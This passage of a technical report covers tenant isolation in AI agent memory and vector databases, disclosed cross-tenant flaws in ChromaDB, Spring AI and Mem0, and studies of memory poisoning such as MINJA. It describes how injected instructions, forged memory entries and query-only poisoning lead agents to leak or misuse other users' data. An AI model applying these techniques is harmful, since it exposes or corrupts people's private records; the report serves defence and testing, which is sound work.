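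The drawback is the overhead of each store. *Configure Multitenancy*, from the vector database maker Qdrant, advises creating a collection per tenant only for a limited number of tenants that need strict isolation. Qdrant limits each cluster in its cloud service to 1,000 collections by default, so a bookkeeping service with 5,000 small clients would need at least five clusters, or a higher limit.

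**Namespaces** divide one index into parts. *Implement multitenancy*, a page from the vector database company Pinecone, recommends one namespace for each tenant. Every read or write targets a single namespace, so a bug that sends the wrong name exposes only one other tenant's data. Pinecone says its serverless system stores each namespace separately and calls this physical isolation, although another Pinecone page describes the separation as only logical. In either case, the application chooses the namespace, and the database will search Birch's if the application sends that name.

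Namespaces can also be much cheaper to search. Pinecone gives the example of 100 tenants with one gigabyte of data each. Searching one tenant's namespace costs one read unit, Pinecone's billing measure, while a filtered search of a single shared namespace costs 100 because it scans every tenant's data. The limit on the number of namespaces ranges from 100 on the cheapest plan to a million on the most expensive.

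A partition in an ordinary database can separate tenants less strictly than a namespace does. PostgreSQL, for example, can partition a table by customer, but a query on the whole table that doesn't filter by customer still reads every partition.

**Metadata filters** are conditions on an entry's labels, such as its owner. They suit a large number of small tenants, and Qdrant recommends them for that purpose. The application must add the condition to every search, including searches that developers write later. If the condition is missing, the database searches all tenants without returning an error, because such a search is valid. Pinecone suggests filters only when isolation isn't a strict requirement or when someone needs to search several tenants at once.

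Even with a correct filter, what Birch writes can affect Alder's search rankings. Many systems combine vector search with keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. By default, Qdrant calculates a word's rarity across all tenants on the same shard, even when the results come from only one. In principle, a tenant could learn which words are common among the others by watching its own scores closely. Since version 1.19, developers can limit the calculation to one tenant.

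**Row-level security** moves the ownership check into the database. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that once an administrator turns it on for a table, the database tests each row against a policy before applying the conditions in the user's query, with a narrow exception for functions that can't leak information. If nobody has written a policy, ordinary users see no rows. Developers will notice that quickly, but a forgotten filter is harder to notice because the query returns a normal-looking result with somebody else's data in it.

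The same policy can cover writes. If Birch tries to insert a row that names Alder as its owner, the database rejects it, which blocks the forged owner label described earlier.

Superusers and accounts with a special bypass permission always bypass the policies, however. A table's owner also bypasses them by default, so an application that connects with the account that created its tables will bypass every policy on them unless the owner chooses otherwise. An application that uses one account for all its customers must also tell the database which customer each request is for. If it identifies the wrong customer, the policy will apply that customer's access rules. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a policy that looks up permissions in another table can also briefly apply an old permission if someone changes it at the same moment.

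In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) compared filtering in application code with filtering in PostgreSQL. When they simulated bugs in the application's filter, 2 of 1,000 queries leaked data, while none leaked with filtering in the database. The 0.2% rate depends on which bugs they chose to simulate, so it doesn't estimate how often real applications leak. They also say that nobody can forget the filter in their design, but their sample query contains the tenant condition as an ordinary line that a programmer has to write. The claim would be true only with a row-level policy. The speed results are more useful. A search limited by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds as a single query and 1.77 milliseconds when the application combined results from two tables.

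Permissions inside a firm complicate all of these designs. If Alder's directors can read the payroll notes and its bookkeepers can't, one store per tenant isn't enough. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) considers building a separate index for each role. Every search then covers only permitted entries, but an entry that five roles can read has to be stored five times. When a role can read most of the data, one shared index with a filter is more efficient.

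For a service like Alder's, the need to guard against developers' own mistakes suggests using row-level security to enforce permissions, with a partition for each tenant for speed. A few large or especially sensitive customers might justify a separate database.

### An experiment with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect of a permission check. They created three artificial tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject. They ran 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and counted a leak whenever the search returned any text the user wasn't allowed to see.

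They ran the test with and without a permission check, which they call gating. They also varied whether the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls ran on the customer's computer (the client) or on the server.

| | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No check (client or server) | 98–100% | 72 of 90 on the client, 56 of 90 on the server |
| With the check (client or server) | 0% | 0 of 90 on each |

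The 98–100% leak rate is for questions aimed at another tenant's documents, which an unchecked search will naturally find. Everyday questions would leak less often. In a separate test with artificial embeddings that made the tenants' documents very similar, 52% of unchecked queries leaked.

The injection probes tried to make the system ignore its restrictions, for example by impersonating someone or pretending to debug the software. Without the ownership check, they leaked data less often than plain questions did. The search returned other tenants' documents without any trick, and the extra wording may have made the queries less similar to those documents. With the check, the wording couldn't change whose documents were returned, because the software took the user's identity from the login, not from the prompt. The absence of leaks therefore follows from the design and would probably hold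 for 9,000 probes as well, as long as the design's assumptions are true.

Arceo and Narsing state four assumptions:

1. The login system assigns each user to the right tenant.
2. Every document gets an owner label when it enters the store, and nobody can change the label.
3. The model may leak anything in its context, so the software must remove forbidden text before building the prompt.
4. The database applies its filters correctly.

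The experiment didn't test the first of these, because it used a simple stand-in for the login system. Real software has broken several of them. The analysis also excludes a compromised server, a dishonest operator, and leaks through timing or shared caches.

The assumption about owner labels is harder to satisfy for an agent's memories than for documents. A document's owner is obvious because a customer uploaded it, but an agent writes a memory from whatever is in its context. If an accountant asks one agent to compare Alder's and Birch's supplier terms, the resulting memory contains both firms' data. The safe choice is to let only people with access to both firms' data read it, much as a summary takes the label of its least trusted source. Stores that several users share on purpose need further rules.

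The experiment measured whether one tenant could read another's entries and did not test whether a tenant could steer another's agent. The same check would still keep Birch's false account number out of Alder's prompt, because it blocks entries based on who owns them, regardless of content.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search: about 14 to contact the login server, about 5 to find the tenant's store, and less than one to evaluate the policy. Few users would notice the delay, because the model took around 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware and three to seven seconds through a commercial service.

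### Why the check belongs on the server

The check also stopped every leak when the agent ran on the client, but that setup relies on the client to choose the checked search. Someone who controls the client can call the unchecked search instead, which brings leakage back to 98–100%. The server should therefore decide which entries a client's question can reach.

The server should treat the language model as an untrusted client. If the model fills in the tenant's name when it calls the search tool, an instruction hidden in an email could make Alder's agent search Birch's notes, and the filter would return them. The server should instead fill in the tenant from the logged-in session, after the model has made its request, and give the model no way to change it.

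Telling the model to ignore other tenants' entries also comes too late, because the entries are already in the context window, where the model might quote them, act on them or save them in a new memory with Alder's label.

Tools other than search can also expose one customer's data to another. Agents often call tools with their own credentials, which may cover every customer, instead of the user's. A reporting tool that reads the whole database could then put Birch's figures into Alder's conversation even though the memory search is secure. Arceo and Narsing therefore want the server to pass the user's permissions with every tool call.

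Running the whole agent loop on the server slows requests much more than the permission check does. It added about three seconds to each request, though the researchers waited for complete responses and expect streaming to make the delay less noticeable. Under heavy load, the versions that ran the loop on the client handled about twice as many requests. A developer who needs that speed could leave the loop on the client and keep only the search and its permission check on the server, provided the server checks every request for the data.

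### Filtering after the search and during it

A server can apply the owner filter during the search or after the search has picked its candidates. Both methods keep Birch's entries out of Alder's prompt, but one can find far more of Alder's own entries than the other.

In the opening example, a top-2 search of the shared store returns Alder's account number and Birch's discount. Filtering by owner after the search removes the discount and leaves only the account number, while filtering during the search returns both the account number and the office hours.

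Losing the office hours doesn't matter, but a large store can lose the account number too. Suppose Alder owns 1% of the entries, and the system fetches 25 candidates to be sure of finding five good ones. If ownership is unrelated to rank, the average number that belong to Alder is

$$25\times0.01=0.25$$

The chance that none of the 25 candidates belongs to Alder is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. In that case, the agent would find nothing and might tell the bookkeeper that it has no record of Norwell's account. The system would have to fetch about 300 candidates for a 95% chance of finding at least one of Alder's entries.

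In practice, ownership and rank are often related. Alder's questions mention Alder's projects and staff, so Alder's entries should rank better than chance. The calculation is most accurate when many tenants keep similar notes, as the customers of a bookkeeping service do.

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with a small database, sqlite-vec, that filtered after the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed and calculated recall, the share of a perfect search's five results that the system found. They don't give the tenant's share of the store, but the last two columns show what it would have been if the tenant had owned 20 pieces of text throughout.

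| Pieces of text in the store | Measured recall | Tenant's share, if it owned 20 | Expected number among 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 20% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.04% | 0.01 |

Dividing the last column by five gives the measured recall exactly. Real measurements would normally scatter a little, so the test data were probably very regular, and the figures shouldn't be used to predict recall in other systems. They also describe a different case from the one above. If Alder's share stays at 1%, the expected recall is 0.25 ÷ 5, or 5%, whether the store has a thousand entries or a million. Recall falls as the store grows only if the tenant's share shrinks, as it does for an early customer whose number of notes stays much the same while thousands of other firms join.

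Filtering after the search also lets one tenant harm another, even if no entry crosses the boundary between them. Someone with an account could save thousands of notes about Norwell, which would fill the candidate list whenever Alder asked about Norwell. The filter would remove them all and return nothing about the supplier to Alder's agent. If a fraudulent email then gave new bank details for Norwell, the agent would have no entry to check them against.

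Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search and report perfect recall with them at every size. Their list includes pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. Large vector stores usually rely on an approximate index, which finds close entries without comparing the query with every one. However, according to the pgvector manual published by Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL company, pgvector applies the filter only after scanning such an index. By default, the common type of index supplies 40 candidates, so on average four remain if the filter matches 10% of rows, and 0.4 if the tenant owns 1% of them.

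To reduce the problem, pgvector (2024) introduced iterative scans, which continue through the index until they have enough results or reach a limit. Developers have to turn them on. The default limit is about 20,000 rows. Alder, with 1% of the store, would have around 200 entries among those rows, but a tenant with one entry in 10,000 would have only about two.

For a small tenant such as Alder, a simpler solution is to use an ordinary index on the owner column to collect all of the tenant's entries, then compare each with the question. Comparing a few thousand embeddings is quick, and the result is exact. For larger tenants, Crunchy Data's manual recommends separate tables or a partition for each customer, and warns that tenants who share an approximate index can affect each other's recall and speed. Qdrant can build a separate search structure for each tenant inside a shared collection.

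Row-level security alone isn't enough. It controls which rows a tenant may see, but a search can still return too few of them if its candidates come from a shared approximate index. A developer should therefore test for both leaked and missing entries. The first test is to search as one tenant, Alder, for an entry that only another tenant, Birch, owns. The second is to fill the store with other tenants' notes on the same subject as one of Alder's entries, then search for that entry as Alder.

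## How tenant isolation has failed in real software

In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in ChromaDB, Spring AI and Mem0 that let one user access another user's data. ChromaDB is an open-source vector store that can hold many tenants, each with its own collections of entries. All three products have some way to tell users or tenants apart, but part of the software ignored it, let the user change it or did not check who was calling. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity rating, usually with a CVSS score from 0 to 10.

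### Finding a collection without checking its owner

ChromaDB gives each collection a unique identifier, called a UUID. According to *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, any logged-in user who sends a collection's UUID can read, add, change or delete its entries, even if the collection belongs to another tenant. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45830.

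Two pieces of code together cause the failure. Every operation on entries calls the same function to find the collection, and that function passes on the UUID without the tenant. The database query then filters by tenant only when it has no UUID. A comment in the code gives the reason that with an identifier "we can uniquely identify the collection so we don't need to filter databases".

The comment is correct that a UUID identifies exactly one collection. But the tenant condition also checked whether the user was allowed to open that collection, and nothing else in the lookup does.

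An attacker needs the UUID, and guessing a random one is impractical, but people rarely protect identifiers as carefully as passwords. UUIDs can end up in logs, error messages and web addresses, and a contractor who once worked on Birch's account may still have one.

Chroma, the company behind the database, rewrote much of it in Rust for version 1.0.0. In a companion advisory with the same title, HiddenLayer reports the same flaw in the Rust code as CVE-2026-8828. One of the affected queries has no tenant condition, and HiddenLayer says Chroma's hosted service uses that query. HiddenLayer relies on the code as evidence and describes no attack on the hosted service, where another layer might check ownership first.

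### Checking a permission without its tenant

A ChromaDB component checks users' roles before each operation. It receives the user, the action and the resource, meaning the tenant, database and collection. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) shows that the component checks whether the user may perform the action but ignores the resource. If an administrator gives Alder's bookkeeper permission to write to Alder's collections, the bookkeeper can therefore write to Birch's too. A user with only read permission can read every tenant's data.

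For this flaw, CVE-2026-45831, the code also includes a comment that the component doesn't support permissions for particular resources. But it is ChromaDB's only built-in component for roles, and the official documentation uses it in its examples. The problem is harder to notice because the log messages show "granted" next to the resource's name, even though the component ignores the resource.

HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) explains why even a stricter authorization component written by a developer would fail with ChromaDB's older programming interface, V1. For every operation on a collection, V1 sends the component an empty tenant and an empty database, so the component can't compare them with the user's permissions. This flaw is CVE-2026-45832. Operators can't turn V1 off, but a custom component could in effect disable it by refusing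 every request with an empty tenant.

Fixing one of these flaws would leave the others open. If Chroma fixed only the role check, V1 would still give it nothing to check. If Chroma fixed V1 as well, Alder's bookkeeper could still name Alder as the tenant, pass the check, and open Birch's collection by sending its UUID. If Chroma fixed only the lookup, the bookkeeper could name Birch as the tenant, and the role check would allow the request.

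### Letting a user's text rewrite the filter

Spring AI lets developers filter a vector search by labels such as owner or department, and translates the filter into the database's query language. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes a flaw in that translation. Spring AI copied user-supplied values into the query without escaping special characters, which would have made the database read them as ordinary text. A user could therefore put query logic into a value and change the condition "the owner is Alder" to "the owner is Alder, or the owner is anyone".

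Spring says that the attacker must be logged in, but SecureLayer7 (2026), the security company whose team found the flaw, says that no login is necessary. The answer probably depends on whether the application requires a login for its search page. SecureLayer7 scored the flaw as a loss of confidentiality only, meaning that an attacker could read data but not change or delete it. A related flaw in Spring AI's connection to the MariaDB database, CVE-2026-22730, also let an attacker delete the whole vector store. Applications that followed the patterns in Spring AI's documentation were vulnerable, so developers had little reason to expect either problem.

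SecureLayer7 reported both flaws on 31 December 2025, and Spring released fixes on 17 March 2026. Two weeks later, the security company Tenable reported that three of Spring AI's database connections still pasted filter text straight into queries. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* describes a test store with five documents from three tenants. A search that should have returned one tenant's two documents returned all five, and a deletion meant for one tenant emptied the store. This time the hostile text was in the label's name instead of its value. Sending user text to the database separately from the query, and accepting label names only from a fixed list, is more durable than escaping one character after another.

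On 27 April, Spring disclosed another flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-40966, in the component that searches saved conversations. The component uses a conversation's identifier to limit each search to that conversation. Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) warns that an attacker could put filter logic in the identifier and read other users' chat histories, including passwords and other secrets. The flaw affects only applications that accept the identifier from the user, and Spring mentions only reading the histories, not writing to them.

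After the injection is fixed, the application still has to check that the conversation belongs to the person who logged in. Without that check, Alder's bookkeeper could send a valid identifier for one of Birch's conversations, with no special characters in it, and the application would accept it.

### Putting everyone in the same conversation

Spring AI also had a default conversation identifier, which it used when a developer didn't supply one. In an application with many users, every request without an identifier got the same default, so those users shared one conversation even if nobody attacked the software. Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) calls the result unintended exposure of data between users.

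Spring's advisory concerns leaked data, but in a shared conversation one user's messages can also affect the answers another user gets. If someone at Birch types "Norwell's account now ends 4417", even as an honest mistake, the model reads it as part of the history when it answers Alder.

The fix removes the default, so a request without an identifier now raises an exception. Some applications will break when their developers upgrade, including single-user ones that the default never harmed. This tradeoff seems reasonable because a developer will probably see the error in the first test, whereas a shared conversation looks normal until a second user arrives.

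A server that connects AI assistants to Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing computing infrastructure, had a similar fault. The Hacker News' *Veeam, Terraform MCP, Django Patch Critical Flaws* (2026) reports that the server told users apart by session identifiers, but in one mode the software library it used didn't make those identifiers unique. The server could therefore use one customer's access token for later customers' requests, whatever token they sent. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. HashiCorp released a fix two weeks before disclosing the flaw in July.

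### Accepting requests without a login

OpenMemory is part of the Mem0 project, with its own programming interface. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-59705* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, that interface didn't require a login. Each memory belonged to a user, but anyone who could reach the interface over the network could read, write or delete a user's memories by supplying that user's identifier. They could also pause the service for everyone.

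Adding a login solves only part of this problem. If a logged-in caller can still supply any user's identifier, the interface has the same weakness as ChromaDB's lookup.

Mem0's main server had similar gaps in version 1.0.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026) records that anyone could create memories without logging in, with a severity of 5.3 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-59285 · Pypi · Mem0Ai* (2026) covers changing and deleting existing memories, which scores 7.5. Adding false entries is more dangerous to an agent than the lower score suggests, because an entry such as "Norwell's account now ends 4417" can outrank the true one even if the attacker leaves the true one unchanged. The score assumes limited damage, which is sensible for many databases, where an extra row is a nuisance.

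### How a direct write avoids the agent's checks

The ChromaDB and Mem0 flaws let an attacker write poisoned memories directly to the store, bypassing both the screening of inputs such as emails and any checks built into the agent. MemoryTrap similarly bypassed Claude Code's write function, but it needed a script on the victim's computer. An attacker exploiting the ChromaDB or Mem0 flaws may need only an account on the same service, or no account at all.

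In the earlier example, the write, retrieval and use rates were 40%, 50% and 50%. A direct write raises the first to 1:

$$1\times0.5\times0.5=0.25$$

The attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to 25% in one later session, and from about 38% to 94% over ten independent sessions, because the write rate no longer limits it. If Alder installs a check that cuts the write rate for emails from 40% to 4%, the chance of a successful attack by email over ten sessions falls to about 4%, but an attacker who can write directly to the store still has a 94% chance.

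A direct write also gives the attacker more control over the entry than an email does. The attacker can choose the exact wording and may be able to label it as confirmed by the user. If the store accepts ready-made embeddings, as ChromaDB does, the embedding doesn't have to match the text. An entry with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would score 1.00 for Alder's question about Norwell's account, whatever its text.

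Changing or deleting entries can be worse than adding them. If the attacker replaces 2290 with 4417 in the true entry, the store contains no contradiction for a later check to find. If the attacker deletes the true entry and then sends the fraudulent email, the agent has no old number to compare with the new one.

A flaw that lets a thief read another tenant's data but not change it can still help with poisoning. A thief who reads Alder's notes can learn which suppliers Alder pays, how it words its entries and which payments need a second approval. The thief can then write an email that looks much more like Alder's ordinary business.

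These attacks are a reason to put write-time validation in a service that alone has permission to change the store. The agent can also reject retrieved entries that lack a valid signature, provided the signing key is kept outside the database. The signature should cover the entry's owner, source and embedding as well as its text, because otherwise an attacker could keep the signed text and change the other fields.

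### Patches and known attacks

The table gives the status of the main flaws.

| Flaw | What it exposed | Affected versions | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB lookup, CVE-2026-45830 | Reading and writing | Python, 0.4.17 onwards | 8.8 | None listed |
| ChromaDB lookup, CVE-2026-8828 | Reading and writing | Rust, 1.0.0 onwards | 8.8 | None listed |
| ChromaDB role check, CVE-2026-45831 | Reading and writing | Python, 0.5.0 onwards | 8.8 | None listed |
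| ChromaDB V1 interface, CVE-2026-45832 | Reading and writing | Python, 0.5.0 onwards | 8.8 | None listed |
| Spring AI filter values, CVE-2026-22729 | Reading | 1.0.0–1.0.3 and 1.1.0–1.1.2 | High, 8.6 | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| Spring AI conversation filter, CVE-2026-40966 | Reading | 1.0.0–1.0.5 and 1.1.0–1.1.4 | Medium | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |
| Spring AI default conversation, CVE-2026-41712 | Reading, and writing to the shared conversation | 1.0.0–1.0.6 and 1.1.0–1.1.5 | High | 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 |
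| Mem0's OpenMemory, CVE-2026-59705 | Reading and writing | Releases up to 2.0.4 listed | 9.3 | A code change, a3154d5 |

Spring AI's users had to upgrade three times between March and May to get all of its fixes, and a team that installed only the March release would still have the other two flaws in the table. The security company IONIX says the OpenMemory component has reached end of life and will get no further updates. IONIX recommends applying the code change or, failing that, blocking access from the internet and putting a separate login service in front of the component.

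ChromaDB users have no fixed version to install, as far as public records show. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), last updated on 28 October, lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version and no fix. Snyk's package health page, *chromadb*, still showed 1.5.9 as the newest release this autumn. Chroma released that version on 5 May, more than five weeks before HiddenLayer published the tenant flaws.

HiddenLayer reported its findings to Chroma on 17 February and followed up by email a week later. It tried to reach Chroma through an industry group for sharing security information in March, then made a last attempt through every channel and social media in April. Chroma didn't respond. HiddenLayer published a different ChromaDB flaw on 18 May and the four tenant flaws on 12 June. SecurityWeek reports that an independent researcher had told Chroma about the May flaw in November 2025 and also got no reply.

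The May flaw lets an attacker run code on ChromaDB's Python server before the server checks the login. HiddenLayer's *Chromatoast served pre auth* recommends the Rust server, which doesn't have that flaw. But the Rust server does have the lookup flaw, so operators who switch need either a separate server for each tenant or a service in front of ChromaDB that keeps its own list of which collections belong to which tenant. They also need their own login system, because Chroma removed its built-in authentication in version 1.0.0.

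None of this shows that anyone has used these flaws against a real company. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in MITRE's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), but it did so little more than an hour after the flaw became public. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-45830* lists an EPSS score of 0.003, which is an estimated chance of about 0.3% that the flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. Spring's advisories and the records for Mem0 mention no attacks. This is mildly reassuring, but such attacks would be hard to spot because the server records an ordinary successful request when a valid user opens the wrong collection.

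A vulnerable package is also less dangerous when nobody can reach the vulnerable part. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026) explains that the company's AI products include ChromaDB but don't run the Python server with the role check in their standard design. One product uses other vector stores, and another uses ChromaDB only as a library inside a program. Red Hat therefore scored the flaw 6.8, using an older version of CVSS than HiddenLayer did. It doesn't plan to fix the flaw in Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, but still lists OpenShift AI as affected. Chainguard's *CGA-3777-46p6-w287* (2026) similarly classes the flaw as a false positive in Open WebUI, a chat interface that includes ChromaDB 1.5.9.

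This would be little reassurance to the operator of a service like Alder's if it ran a shared ChromaDB server, because the attacker could be another paying customer. Red Hat generally advises letting only trusted clients connect, but it acknowledges in its notes on the lookup flaw that this doesn't stop users who are already logged in. For strict separation, Red Hat suggests giving each tenant its own ChromaDB installation.

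### Tests an operator can run

An operator can look for most of these flaws with two test tenants, called Alder and Birch in the table. Each tenant needs a user with normal permissions and an entry with distinctive text, so that a leak is easy to recognise.

| Test | Correct result | Flaws it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| As Alder, try every operation on Birch's collection, using its real identifier | Refusal, with Birch's entries unchanged | ChromaDB's lookup, role check and V1 interface |
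| Leave out the tenant or conversation, then send an empty one | Refusal | ChromaDB's V1 interface, Spring AI's default conversation |
| As Alder, name Birch as the tenant or user | Refusal, or only Alder's data | ChromaDB's role check, Mem0's chosen user |
| Put quotation marks and other query punctuation in each field that reaches a filter | Refusal, or a search for that exact text | Spring AI's filter flaws |
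| Send a request with no login | Refusal | Mem0's open interface |
| Alternate requests from Alder and Birch | Each gets only its own data | The reused Terraform token |

The tests have to cover every route. ChromaDB uses the same lookup for six operations on entries: add, get, query, update, delete, and a combined update-or-insert. Testing each one in both versions of the programming interface takes 12 requests as Alder against Birch's collection and 12 as Birch against Alder's. Testing only the newer interface would miss V1's empty tenant. Cyborg's *Tenant Isolation Keeps Breaking in Vector Databases* (2026) similarly recommends listing every route that carries a tenant's identity and confirming that each one enforces isolation without relying on a later layer.

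A refusal can also be misleading. If Alder's test user has no write permission anywhere, the server will refuse to change Birch's entry and the faulty role check will appear to work. The operator should first confirm that the user can make the same change in Alder's own collection. After the test, the operator should check Birch's store directly instead of trusting the error message. In the ChromaDB flaw that HiddenLayer published in May, the server rejected the request only after running the attacker's code.

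To pass the tests reliably, the server should take the tenant from the login on every request, never from text that the user or the model supplies. If an application must accept a conversation ID, it should check that the conversation's owner matches the login. A missing tenant should always cause an error, because many programs treat an empty value as "no filter" and can return other tenants' data.

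These tests can't prove that a system is secure. The punctuation test is the weakest, because it finds only mistakes in how the system handles the inputs the tester thought to try. Someone who had tested only the values in Spring AI's filters would have missed the label names that Tenable used. Operators should repeat all the tests after each upgrade and whenever a developer adds a route.

### What separate encryption keys can do

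Cyborg argues that better checks aren't enough, because any check written in code can be wrong. It proposes encrypting each tenant's data with its own key, kept outside the database. If Alder's bookkeeper opened Birch's collection through the lookup flaw, the database would return unreadable data. Cyborg sells a vector database that works this way, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

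Cyborg's argument for encryption is still good for flaws like ChromaDB's. Encryption adds a second barrier that works even when the lookup is wrong, and it protects embeddings as well as text. But Cyborg overstates the problem when it calls it unfixable in ordinary code. Spring's default conversation was a mistake in ordinary code, and Spring fixed it by raising an error.

How much the keys help depends on how the software chooses them. If it chooses by login, Alder's bookkeeper gets Alder's key, which can't decrypt Birch's entries. If it chooses by the collection's owner or by a name in the request, it will fetch Birch's key and decrypt Birch's entries for the bookkeeper. An interface like OpenMemory's, where callers choose whose memories to open, could also give them the key to those memories. Code still decides which key to use, even though Cyborg wants buyers to look for "a cryptographic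 boundary, not a conditional check".

Customer-managed encryption keys let customers of a hosted service cut off access to their data, but they don't separate tenants if the service decrypts data for every request it accepts. According to its *Changelog*, Chroma introduced such keys in December 2025, two months before HiddenLayer reported the tenant flaws.

Keys can also limit direct writes. If the encryption detects tampering and the software rejects entries that fail that check, an attacker without Alder's key can't create an entry that decrypts to a sentence the attacker chose. The attacker may still be able to delete Alder's entries or overwrite them with garbage. Encryption can't restore the true account number, so Alder also needs backups and a check on who may delete entries.

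Encryption does not stop the original email fraud, because every request comes from the right tenant and uses the correct key. Alder's agent encrypts the entry about account 4417 with Alder's key and decrypts it with the same key when a payment comes up.

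## When users share one memory on purpose

Tenant isolation keeps Birch's staff out of Alder's notes, but people within Alder may want to read one another's. If one bookkeeper finds that the bank rejects transfers without an invoice number, every colleague's agent could use that information. Many organisations therefore let several users share a memory, but anyone who can add to it can mislead everyone who reads it.

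### What pooling gains and what it risks

Pooling procedures across users helps agents modestly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences private. On web tasks, access to other users' procedures raised the share of steps agents completed correctly by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, compared with agents limited to their own user's procedures. This test excluded the user's own experience of the website, so it measures the benefit on an unfamiliar site. On personal errands such as ordering deliveries, the gain was 1 to 2.5 points.

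The researchers also tried showing agents other users' preferences, labelled as hints. On both benchmarks that included this option, all four models scored lower on average than they did with shared procedures alone.

Suppose an organisation has 100 users and each account has a 1% chance of being hijacked this year. With private memories, hijackers' entries reach one user's agent on average. The chance that at least one account is hijacked is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If all the users share one memory, a single hijacker's entries can reach all 100 agents, so the expected number of exposed users rises from 1 to 63.

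### An attack by an ordinary user

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who only types requests and reads the replies. The attacker doesn't need to hijack an account and can't edit the memory store or change other people's requests.

The attack depends on a memory bank that users share. The agent saves past requests with the reasoning it used, and retrieves the most similar records as examples for new requests. Through a series of requests, the attacker gets the agent to save records with faulty reasoning about a chosen subject. When another user asks about that subject, the agent imitates the faulty records. In a hospital, for example, it might answer a question about one patient with another patient's prescriptions.

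The researchers attacked three agents. EHRAgent writes code to query medical records, and they tested it on MIMIC-III and eICU, two databases of real patient records. RAP shops in a simulated online store. They built the third agent themselves to answer multiple-choice questions. In each setting they tried nine substitutions, such as swapping one patient or product for another, and mixed 10 or 15 hostile requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones.

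| Agent and data | Model | Write rate | Later questions answered the attacker's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. Later papers often summarise them as over 95% and over 70%, though half of the settings fell below 70% on the second measure. The researchers counted later answers whether or not every hostile request had worked, so the last column is already an end-to-end rate for the whole series of requests, and multiplying it by the write rate would count failed requests twice.

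The agents' rules for saving records help explain these high write rates. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent stored everything they did. RAP stored only requests that it had carried out to the user's satisfaction, but when a request is hostile, the user it has to satisfy is the attacker.

Other users would have had little reason to suspect anything. On questions that didn't involve the attacker's subject, the medical and shopping agents scored less than two points lower than before, but the question-answering agent scored ten points lower.

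Models newer than GPT-4 are also vulnerable. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran MINJA against groups of eight cooperating agents, three of them controlled by the attacker. With no defence, 51% of the honest agents' final answers on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were wrong after the agent had retrieved a hostile record, as were 75% on Gemma 4 31B. These figures include any wrong answer, not only the one the attacker wanted, so they can't be compared directly with MINJA's.

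### What happens when the store already holds honest records

In the MINJA experiments, the agents' memory banks started with four records or none. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how much that affected the attack. They used a medical-records agent whose memory doctors, nurses and other staff share. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data, and sent two hostile requests, in 50 different wordings. The agent retrieved up to three past records for each question.

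With an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, close to MINJA's 57% on MIMIC-III. The researchers also tested a store that already held six legitimate records, four of them general medical queries and two about the same patient. Success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o mini and to zero on Llama.

Honest records help in two ways. They compete for places in the prompt, and they give the model correct examples to follow. The researchers separated these effects to some extent by retrieving more records, this time after four hostile requests:

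| Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

The store held six legitimate records and four malicious ones, so a search for ten should have returned all of them. The malicious records then didn't have to compete with legitimate ones to be retrieved, but the attack still succeeded less often than against an empty store, probably because the search also returned correct examples.

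The exact percentages may not be reliable. The experiment used one pair of patients, and the number of trials behind the 6.67% figure is unclear because it isn't a whole number of successes out of 50. The agent also ranked records by how many single-character edits separated them from the question. This favours short, benign questions about the same patient over malicious ones with extra text, and an embedding search might rank them differently.

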